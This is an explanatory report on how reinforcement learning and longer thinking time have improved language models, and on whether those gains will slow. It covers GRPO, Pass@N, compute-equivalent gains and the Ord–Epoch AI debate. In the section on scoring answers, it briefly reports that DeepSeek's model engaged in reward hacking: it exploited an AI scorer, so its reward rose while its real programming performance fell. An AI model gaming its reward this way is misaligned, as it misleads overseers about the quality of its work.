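# Whether AI gains from reinforcement learning and longer thinking time will continue, and what this means for near-term forecasts

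## How models are trained to reason and given time to think

A large language model is an AI system that writes text a small piece at a time, using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to work out what should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. For several years developers improved them largely by training bigger models on more text. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the model's accuracy rose smoothly with the computation used for reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, and with the computation used on each question after training. Other developers adopted both methods, and models have improved fast since, especially in mathematics and programming. Researchers and forecasters disagree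 about whether the improvement will slow down, hold its pace or become self-reinforcing. Much of the disagreement is about how the two methods work and how much computation each further gain requires.

### Pre-training

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this trillions of times. The Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained its DeepSeek-V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books.

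Such text contains a lot of worked mathematics and computer code, so a model that predicts it well can also produce plausible attempts at new problems. DeepSeek's researchers regard this ability as the basis for later training, in which the model produces candidate solutions and reinforcement learning finds the good ones. The model before reinforcement learning is called the base model. Developers no longer rely only on text written by people. Anthropic listed synthetic data alongside internet text and other datasets in its June 2026 description of how it trained Claude Fable 5.

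### One round of reinforcement learning

A base model given a mathematics problem continues with whatever tends to follow such problems in its training data, which may be a good solution or a bad one. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. RL is simplest to apply to checkable tasks, which a program can score automatically, such as a sum with a known answer or code with tests.

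Most leading developers disclose little about this stage. DeepSeek is the main exception, as Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, pointed out in 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the company's training process, and a longer technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the settings. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained with RL directly from the base model, without any human examples of good reasoning. The method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and still used for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

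A round starts with 32 problems, and the current model writes 16 answers to each. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The model is instructed only to write its reasoning first and then its final answer in a marked place. A program then scores each answer without judging the reasoning. In mathematics, an answer earns 1 if the final result matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the answer against a set of tests. A further reward covers the required format.

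Next, the training program compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $A_i$ is the advantage, which is how many standard deviations the answer's reward is above or below the group's mean. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times and writes 408, 398, 418 and 308. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If three of the four were right, each right answer would get only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and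 the model learns nothing from the group. RL therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time, and the supply of those problems changes as the model improves.

The last step is the adjustment itself. The training program changes the parameters so as to increase

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

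where $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Raising $J$ means making answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. The clip is a brake: once an answer's probability has moved by more than the margin $\varepsilon$ in the right direction, moving it further gains nothing. $D_i$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting, which DeepSeek kept very low, at 0.001. Every token in an answer shares the answer's advantage. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty working therefore gets the same encouragement as a sound one.

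Then the cycle repeats with the adjusted model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. To save time, DeepSeek generated enough answers at once for 16 updates. The usual older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model of similar size to predict from a half-written answer how well the whole will score. This prediction is hard when the model may later revise what it first wrote. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory a second model would need. Researchers outside DeepSeek also use GRPO. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran it for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers to each problem.

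Although the reward covered only the final answer and its format, the model's responses grew much longer during training. The model increasingly checked its results and tried other approaches, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. This written working is called the chain of thought, and a reasoning model is one that has learned, largely through RL, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Longer responses help because the model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token and can build on, or correct, what it has already written. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. One jump came at update 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens. Part of the apparent gain from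 training therefore comes from longer thinking, and the two effects are hard to separate.

RL was also cheap in this early case. DeepSeek reports that training R1-Zero took about 101,000 chip-hours, or $202,000 at $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that training the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, cost around $6 million at the same hourly price. The RL compute, meaning the computation spent on the RL stage, therefore cost about a thirtieth as much.

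The method depends on scoring answers accurately and quickly. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because their correctness was hard to determine, and it made little use of software-engineering tasks because running the tests took too long. A second AI model can score answers when no fixed rule can, but DeepSeek's researchers saw the main model learn to exploit such a scorer. Its reward for helpfulness kept rising while its performance on programming contests fell. Getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended is called reward hacking.

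### Computation spent on each question

Inference compute is the computation a model uses each time someone runs it. The simplest way to increase it is to let the model write a longer chain of thought. Reasoning models already write little for an easy math problem and thousands of tokens for a hard one, and some developers let users set a token budget. Epoch AI found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with "extended thinking" switched on.

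A model can also make many attempts in parallel, with one answer chosen from among them. If the question has a short answer, the choice can be made by taking the most common one. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. It reached 93% when a trained scoring model ranked 1,000 attempts. Voting helps only where the most common answer is right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the same 64-way vote raised o1's accuracy only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and accuracy on the biology questions fell from 69.2% to 68.4%.

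When answers can be checked automatically, a checker can select better ones than a vote can. OpenAI tested a version of o1 with extra programming training on the tasks from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. Choosing the 50 at random from the model's many attempts would have earned 156 points on average, while choosing them with the help of tests and a trained scorer earned 213. With 10,000 submissions allowed, the model scored 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold, without any selection, because the contest's own grader identified the programs that worked. The model could therefore already write many of the winning programs, but under the normal rules it had no reliable way to identify them.

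Agent runs use inference compute over a longer period. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or an instruction to run some code, and a program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the result and decides on the next step. A run may last hundreds of steps, and each one adds to the compute used, but the model gets information it could not get by reasoning alone, such as the error message from a failed test. DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools when it was released in January 2025, though DeepSeek thought this would be easy to fix. For *DeepSeek-V4*, the company trained a specialist model for agent tasks.

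### Why many attempts help: Pass@N

Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts, and Pass@1 is its one-attempt accuracy. For a single problem the arithmetic is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

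$$\text{Pass@}N = 1-(1-p)^N$$

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will very probably solve it within a thousand, but more tries don't help a model that can never solve it. Pass@N therefore matters to the dispute over RL. If training only makes a model solve in one try the problems it could already solve within a thousand, Pass@1 will rise but Pass@1,000 will not.

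For a whole benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), the formula has to be applied to each problem and the results averaged. Applying it to the average success rate can give a badly wrong result. On a puzzle task named BoxNet, the base model that Cheng and colleagues tested had a Pass@1 of 3.8%. If every puzzle had that same chance of being solved, 1,024 attempts would solve practically all of them. But the measured Pass@1,024 was 34%, because all the successes came from a minority of the puzzles.

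Estimating $p$ from a few attempts causes a smaller error. Chen and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that putting the measured success rate into the formula underestimates Pass@N on average. They proposed instead counting what share of the possible sets of N answers include at least one right answer. In the four-answer example above, with one right answer, three of the six possible pairs include it, so Pass@2 is 50%. The formula with $p = 0.25$ gives 44%.

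### Reading a chart with a logarithmic axis

OpenAI's charts for o1 plot accuracy against computation on a logarithmic axis, and the points rise in close to a straight line. In a log-linear relation like this, accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time computation is multiplied by a fixed factor, such as ten. Epoch AI saw roughly the same shape in DeepSeek's training results.

When computation is plotted on a logarithmic axis, a straight line means that each further point takes much more computation than the last, whereas on an ordinary axis each point would take the same amount. For example, a model might score 40% with one unit of computation and gain 10 points for every tenfold increase. It would reach 50% with 10 units, 60% with 100 and 70% with 1,000. These three gains take 9, 90 and 900 extra units, so each takes ten times as much as the one before. With a flatter line, a tenfold increase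 adds fewer points, but the pattern is the same. Since no score can pass 100%, the line must eventually bend, which is why some researchers fit S-shaped curves to RL results.

Such a chart does not show time, so the yearly gain depends on how fast developers increase their computation. If they multiply it by ten every year, the model in this example gains a steady 10 points a year. If they multiply it by four, which was Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of yearly growth in the largest training runs, it gains about 6 points a year.

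### Three meanings of "keep compounding"

Here, "compounding" means that gains in capability themselves raise the rate of later gains, as interest on savings earns interest. People who expect AI's gains to "keep compounding" may mean this, or they may mean only that progress stays steady at, say, 10 points a year, or that it speeds up, from 10 points one year to 15 the next.

Progress can be steady without any feedback if returns are log-linear and the budget grows by the same factor each year. It can also speed up merely because investors put in more money. To state the causal claim exactly, let $S$ be the capability of the best models and $I$ the inputs that developers control, such as chips, money and staff. The rate of progress is then some function $f(S, I)$, and gains compound if $f$ rises with $S$ while $I$ stays fixed. As models improve, they can help build their successors, which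 raises $f$, but the easier improvements also run out, which lowers it. Gains therefore compound only if the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty. We can't tell from a rising trend line whether it does, because chips, money and staff have all been growing at the same time.

### How training and thinking time feed each other

The two methods themselves are one possible source of such feedback. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A checker can pick out a successful attempt, so the inference compute used on the ten attempts produces training data. A developer can then train the next model on that data, so that it does in one attempt what used to take ten.

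DeepSeek built its main model, DeepSeek-R1, in this way. The team took an intermediate model that had already been through RL, sampled several answers to each of many problems and kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, retrained the base model on all of them and applied RL again. It also used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. The DeepSeek-V4 team used GRPO to train separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and other fields, then trained one general model to match them. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 had also learned in part from an earlier version of R1.

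Some evidence suggests that better models produce better training answers. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, a small model that trained on its own fresh answers as it improved did much better than one that trained on answers from the starting model. The gap appeared late, once the two sets of answers had become more different. The stages of DeepSeek-R1 show how much one round of the loop added in 2025. The intermediate model, which wrote the answers, scored 74.0% on the AIME. The base model scored 78.1% after being retrained on the filtered answers and the other examples. The final round of RL raised the score to 79.8%. DeepSeek's researchers attribute the small size of this last gain to the large amount of RL on reasoning in the earlier stages.

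## How large the gains have been and where they came from

Reasoning models did far better than earlier models on tests of mathematics, science and programming, and scores kept rising through 2026. Researchers who disagree about where AI is heading mostly accept these published scores. They agree less about what caused the rise, because developers added reinforcement learning and let models think for longer at the same time as they built larger models and collected better data.

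### The first results

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4o, its leading general-purpose model at the time. Each model had one attempt at each question, except in the simulated Codeforces programming contests, where OpenAI allowed 10 submissions.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH (a broader set of competition problems) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
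| GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, as a rating) | 808 | 1,673 |

These figures come from the announcement's appendix; the main text lists GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%. The gain was uneven even within science. On the physics questions in GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 92.8% against GPT-4o's 59.5%, but in biology it scored only 69.2% against 61.6%. On Codeforces, o1's rating was higher than that of 89% of human competitors, while GPT-4o's was higher than that of 11%.

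The table shows the size of the gain but not its cause, because the comparison held almost nothing fixed except the questions. OpenAI ran o1 with the maximum thinking time and did not identify its base model in the announcement. GPT-4o is the likely predecessor, but o1 may also have had better data or other improvements.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was a cleaner test because DeepSeek changed a single base model only through RL, so a larger model or more pre-training can't explain its rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. But DeepSeek did not hold thinking time fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what the trained model would have scored with answers as short as the base model's.

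The later stages of DeepSeek's work show that training data can also matter a great deal. On Aider-Polyglot, a test of practical programming in several languages, R1-Zero scored only 12.2%, while the finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 53.3%. Much of the gain came in one step, when the team retrained the base model on a wider collection of examples and the score rose from 25.6% to 44.8%. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this rise to the software-engineering data and general text in the collection. The same step added only four points on the AIME.

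### The gain measured in pre-training compute

A gain of 65 points on one test is hard to compare with a gain of 27 points on another. In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI put such gains on a common scale by asking how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain.

Their method relies on the regular way in which scores rise with pre-training compute. They first collected the scores and training compute of models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve $f$ that predicts a model's score from its compute. They then took the reasoning model's score, $s_R$, and read off the curve how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach it. Finally they divided this amount by $C_0$, the compute that the developer actually used to train the non-reasoning counterpart:

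$$\text{Compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(s_R)}{C_0}$$

Suppose GPT-4o took one unit of compute to train and the curve reaches o1's score at nine units. The compute-equivalent gain is then 9, which is roughly what Ho and Berg found on GPQA Diamond. They think the reasoning models they studied probably took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts, so OpenAI got the effect of a ninefold increase with a small fraction of that compute.

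Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for other OpenAI models, for two mathematics tests, and for Anthropic's move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 (no gain) to 100, with a central value of about 10. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a tenfold gain equals about 20 months of growth, and a hundredfold gain equals more than three years.

The range is wide partly because the data are limited. Ho and Berg could not fit a curve for DeepSeek, Qwen or Grok models, and they had to guess some of the pairs, such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, though OpenAI may have built o3 on the newer GPT-4.1. They also did not account for improvements in pre-training methods. Later models in a family benefit from better methods as well as more compute, so the curve overstates how much compute alone improves performance. An ordinary model would therefore need more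 compute to match o1 than the curve predicts, and the true gain would be larger than the estimate.

The compute-equivalent gain is also hard to interpret because it depends on how much inference compute the tester pays for. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a larger gain when it was allowed to think for longer. Developers pay for pre-training once, while longer thinking adds to the cost of every question. A tenfold gain that comes mostly from longer thinking is therefore worth less to a company with many users than an actual tenfold increase in pre-training compute. To know how much less, we have to divide the gain between the two methods.

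### Dividing the gain between training and thinking time

Users can switch off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, which let Ho and Berg estimate the effects of training and thinking time separately. They treated the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off as the effect of training, and any further improvement with it on as the effect of thinking time. The two effects were about equal. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so if a tenfold gain is split evenly, each contributes a factor of about 3.2.

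Ho and Berg acknowledged a flaw in this split. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain they credited to training came from longer answers.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to correct for this. He used Epoch AI's data on the same two models and plotted each score against the average number of tokens per answer, on a logarithmic axis. The points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at different thinking budgets lie close to a straight line, and the single point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet lies a little below it. Ord calls the vertical gap between that point and the line the RL boost, which is the improvement at a fixed number of tokens. The rest of the gain comes from moving along the line to longer answers.

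In symbols, let $s_B$ be the score of the older model and $s_R$ the score of the reasoning model. Let $n_0$ be the number of tokens the older model normally uses and $n_1$ the larger number that the reasoning model can use. The total gain is then

$$s_R(n_1) - s_B(n_0) = \underbrace{[s_R(n_0) - s_B(n_0)]}_{\text{same number of tokens}} + \underbrace{[s_R(n_1) - s_R(n_0)]}_{\text{more tokens}}$$

Ord's results for three tests, in percentage points, are below. MATH level 5 is the hardest part of the MATH test, and OTIS Mock AIME is a set of practice problems in the style of the AIME.

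| Test | Gain at the same number of tokens | Gain from more tokens | Total gain | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 34 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 49 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the 28-point gain took about 30 times as many tokens, so the model cost about 30 times as much per use. Ord concluded that most of the benefit of RL came from the longer answers it made possible.

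These figures depend on several assumptions. Ord followed Ho and Berg in assuming that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic made other improvements in between, they are part of the gain at the same number of tokens, and the effect of RL at that length is even smaller. Ord also had to extend the line to the older model's answer length, because the reasoning model wrote about twice as much even at its shortest setting. A straight line can't hold near 0% or 100%, so Ord also tried S-shaped curves and found that the gain from more tokens was still by far the larger part.

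The more serious limit is that the figures describe one pair of models from one company, early in the use of RL. Ord does not know whether ten times as much RL would improve the model's performance at every answer length or mainly let it make good use of still longer answers. The split between these two kinds of gain could be quite different in later models.

### Why the split depends on the order

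Ord's calculation applies RL first, at the old answer length, and adds the extra tokens afterwards. One could also begin by giving the older model more tokens and apply RL afterwards:

$$s_R(n_1) - s_B(n_0) = \underbrace{[s_B(n_1) - s_B(n_0)]}_{\text{more tokens}} + \underbrace{[s_R(n_1) - s_B(n_1)]}_{\text{RL}}$$

The order doesn't change the total gain, but it may change how much is attributed to RL and how much to extra tokens. Imagine that the older model scores 40% at its normal length and 42% with 30 times as many tokens, because it mostly repeats itself or drifts off topic. The reasoning model scores 46% at the short length and 74% at the long one. In Ord's order, which counts RL first, RL contributes 6 points and extra tokens contribute 28. In the reverse order, extra tokens contribute 2 points and RL contributes 32. Most of the gain appears only when both changes are present, so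 there is no single correct way to divide it.

Ord's data can't show how the older model would perform with very long answers, but OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o give a rough idea of how little is gained from extra computation without the right training. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by about 4 points on the AIME and 5.5 on GPQA Diamond. A single long answer from o1 beat a single answer from GPT-4o by 65 points on the AIME and 27 on GPQA Diamond. Voting among short answers differs from thinking at length because the model can't build on or correct its earlier attempts. Even so, OpenAI could not have matched o1 just by having GPT-4o vote among 64 answers.

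DeepSeek-R1-Zero is further evidence of this, because its long chains of thought developed during RL even though DeepSeek did not reward length. Ord accepts this and says that RL teaches a model to use long chains productively. The decomposition is therefore better evidence about the cost of the gains than about their cause. Most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement on these tests would have disappeared if Anthropic had limited it to its predecessor's answer length, but this does not show that Anthropic could have achieved the improvement without RL.

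For forecasts, this means the two methods may reach their limits together. If RL stopped teaching models to use longer chains, extra thinking time would soon add little, and if long answers became too expensive, much of what RL had taught would go unused. A developer can avoid part of the cost by training the next model on the last one's successful answers, as DeepSeek did.

### The record up to late 2026

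Most of the tests that OpenAI used for o1 are now too easy to tell the best models apart. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, are available for most of the period since o1. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions, which have short answers that a program can grade (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). The organisers first tried each question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts passed this check and went on to human reviewers. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the final set and o1 scored 8.0%.

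Scores rose slowly at first. In September 2025, every reported result was still below 30%, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In Anthropic's spring 2026 tests, described on a web page also titled *Humanity’s Last Exam*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. The highest score here is Claude Fable 5.2's, reported in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

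| Date | Model | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | No | 2.7% |
| Early 2025 | o1 | No | 8.0% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | No | 56.8% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | 64.7% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | 74.2% |

The rise from 8.0% to 74.2% somewhat overstates how much the models improved. Tools added about 8 points to Claude Mythos Preview's score, and o1 had none. The organisers also lowered the early scores by filtering out questions that models of that time could answer. For this reason, Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes near zero. Some official answers are also wrong, and *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, measures how such flaws distort reported accuracy. These problems don't come close to explaining the whole rise. Without tools, the best score on the full set went from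 8.0% to 56.8% in little more than a year.

AI has improved even faster in mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

We can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from RL, thinking time, larger models or better data. Size probably played some part. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* cites the testing company Artificial Analysis, which found that among models with published parameters, larger ones tend to answer more factual questions correctly. Claude Fable 5 set a record on that kind of test, a hint that it is larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. On Humanity's Last Exam, which also rewards specialist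 knowledge, it scored 53% in Artificial Analysis's tests, over seven points more than Claude Opus 4.8.

Thinking time has grown as well. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model wrote 275 million tokens on a set of tests at its maximum setting, while the median for comparable models was 72.8 million. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the model's gain from 42.5% to 51.4% on a business automation test essentially to spending more.

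A stronger model can also match a weaker one while thinking less. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives costs from FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether code changes are good enough for real software projects. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task at its "high" setting. The lower-priced Claude Opus 5.5 got almost the same score at its maximum setting, but averaged $12.82 a task. Published comparisons often mix such settings. Anthropic's chart for this test, for example, shows Claude Fable 5.2 at its second-highest setting and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium.

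The contribution of data is the hardest for outsiders to judge. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to discover by playing. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it in 2026, when the best model from another company had 7.8%. The test's organisers attributed the score to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Claude Opus 5 did no better than Claude Fable 5, although it was about ten points ahead on ARC-AGI-3. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 but can't confirm that it happened. Even confirming it would not show whether the gain came from data or RL, because a developer can use new puzzles as RL tasks.

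The software around a model also affects its score. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard software and 97.7% with the developer's own.

To separate these causes, a developer would have to run experiments that change one at a time. Ord notes that people inside the leading companies could easily use their own data to divide the gains between RL and thinking time. Outsiders can only compare successive public models, so any improvement from other sources makes RL look more effective than it was.

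## The case that the gains will slow

The argument for slower progress is that further gains from RL will become more expensive. RL started as a very small part of training, so developers could multiply it many times over without adding much to their total spending. Once RL is a large part of the total, ten times as much RL takes several times as many chips, or several times as long. Josh You of Epoch AI made this argument in May 2025, and Toby Ord published a more pessimistic version that October.

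### Why RL could not keep its early pace

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and said that o3 had used ten times as much training compute. Josh You of Epoch AI took this to mean compute for reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's chart, an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scores about 25% on the AIME, which would be very unlikely if the chart counted all training compute.

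At that pace, RL compute would grow a thousandfold in a year. Total compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold. Since RL is part of the total, its growth has to fall to the total's rate sooner or later. Let $R$ be the RL compute of a current model and $T$ the compute of the largest training runs. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold steps a year and a fourfold increase is about 0.6 of a step, so RL catches up after

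$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(T/R)}{3 - 0.6}\ \text{years}$$

Epoch AI had estimated that DeepSeek-R1, a model about as good as o1, used 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for RL, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months, it would close this gap of about 170 times in 11 months. With tenfold growth every three or five months, it would take 8 or 15 months. On these rough figures, the two growth rates could be expected to meet by 2026.

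The starting figure could be badly wrong without changing this timeline much. Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, whereas DeepSeek's own figures for R1-Zero imply about a thirtieth. Even if the gap were ten times larger, RL would need only five more months to close it. Epoch AI also looked at Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, where RL took less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, where it took less than 0.01%. Both companies had first trained their models on solutions written by other reasoning models, so these low figures may be a poor guide to o1 or o3.

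Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described the same situation more hopefully in January 2025. He wrote that raising RL spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were hurrying to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions. That would be an increase of a thousandfold or more, which no company could repeat from the new level.

If scores rise log-linearly with RL compute, a slowdown in compute growth from 3 tenfold increases a year to 0.6 would cut RL's yearly contribution to a fifth. Josh You said only that progress might slow. A shortage of suitable hard problems, or the cost of the experiments needed to find out what works, could slow it further. But much of the early progress may have come from better data and algorithms, which could keep improving after compute growth slows.

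### Half the slope, the square of the compute

You's argument is about how fast RL compute can grow. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, adds that each tenfold increase improves performance rather little. Ord's evidence is two OpenAI charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Over a roughly 100-fold increase in compute, accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% with more RL and from about 20% to about 80% with more inference.

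So each tenfold increase in inference compute adds 30 points, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about half as many. On a logarithmic axis this is a bigger difference than it looks. Write $b_{\text{inf}}$ and $b_{\text{RL}}$ for the two slopes, in points per tenfold increase. A gain of $\Delta$ points needs $\Delta/b$ tenfold increases, so if multiplying inference by $k_{\text{inf}}$ gives a certain gain, RL has to grow by

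$$k_{\text{RL}} = k_{\text{inf}}^{\,b_{\text{inf}}/b_{\text{RL}}} = 100^{2} = 10{,}000$$

to give the same one. Half the slope means squaring the factor. On a smaller scale, ten times as much RL is worth about as much as three times as many tokens.

The ratio of the slopes is an exponent here, so small errors in reading the chart matter. A rise from 33% to 66% is strictly 16.5 points per tenfold increase, not 15, which makes the answer about 4,300. A later OpenAI chart, which continues the curve from o1 to o3, shows a similar slope over a longer range. The score rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase.

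Ord also compared successive models at different thinking times. On OpenAI's charts, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. This is what the rule predicts for a model with ten times as much RL. GPT-5 has the same threefold advantage over o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. A tenfold increase in RL would fit that result too, but it is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not said how much RL went into GPT-5.

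Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, objects that the slopes come from a small number of points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis. Ord later found a version of the chart with relative values marked, and it confirms the hundredfold range. The small number of points is a more serious problem, since nearly all of them come from one company and one mathematics contest.

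Epoch AI's more important objection is that a better training method can change the slope. In one study of RL at much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. If any company did the same at full scale, RL's slope would match that of inference and Ord's factor would drop from 10,000 to 100. Epoch AI thinks some such improvement is likely. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, RL was such a small part of the training cost that the company had little reason to make it efficient, and much of the work since has gone into applying RL to new subjects.

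### What the exchange rate leaves out

An exchange rate between RL and inference also makes sense only while both still help. Extra thinking time eventually stops helping any given model, and one purpose of RL is to raise the level at which that happens. By Ord's rule, if Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had been allowed to think a hundred times longer before it went through RL, it should have improved as much as it would from 10,000 times more RL. Few people would expect that to work, and GPT-4o's small gains from voting among 64 answers suggest that it wouldn't.

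Epoch AI makes the same point about longer tasks, some of which a model could not do until it had more RL, however long it thought. But it also agrees with much of Ord's case. If a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, more thinking is often cheaper than more RL. When RL does make new tasks possible, it does so largely through longer outputs, which cost more.

The main disagreement is over what this means for the pace of progress. If each round of RL lets models make good use of more thinking time, progress can continue for as long as customers will pay for the thinking. Epoch AI is fairly unconcerned about the cost because the price of any given level of performance has been falling quickly. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that part of the rising cost reflects larger tasks, which would also cost more to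 have a person do.

### When RL stops being cheap

Scaling up RL was worthwhile at first, even though it took a large increase in RL compute to get a modest gain, because RL used so little compute to begin with. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on pre-training and one on RL. Ten times as much RL raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. Getting the same gain from longer thinking would take three times as many tokens on every question from every user. Once RL has grown, another tenfold increase takes much more compute.

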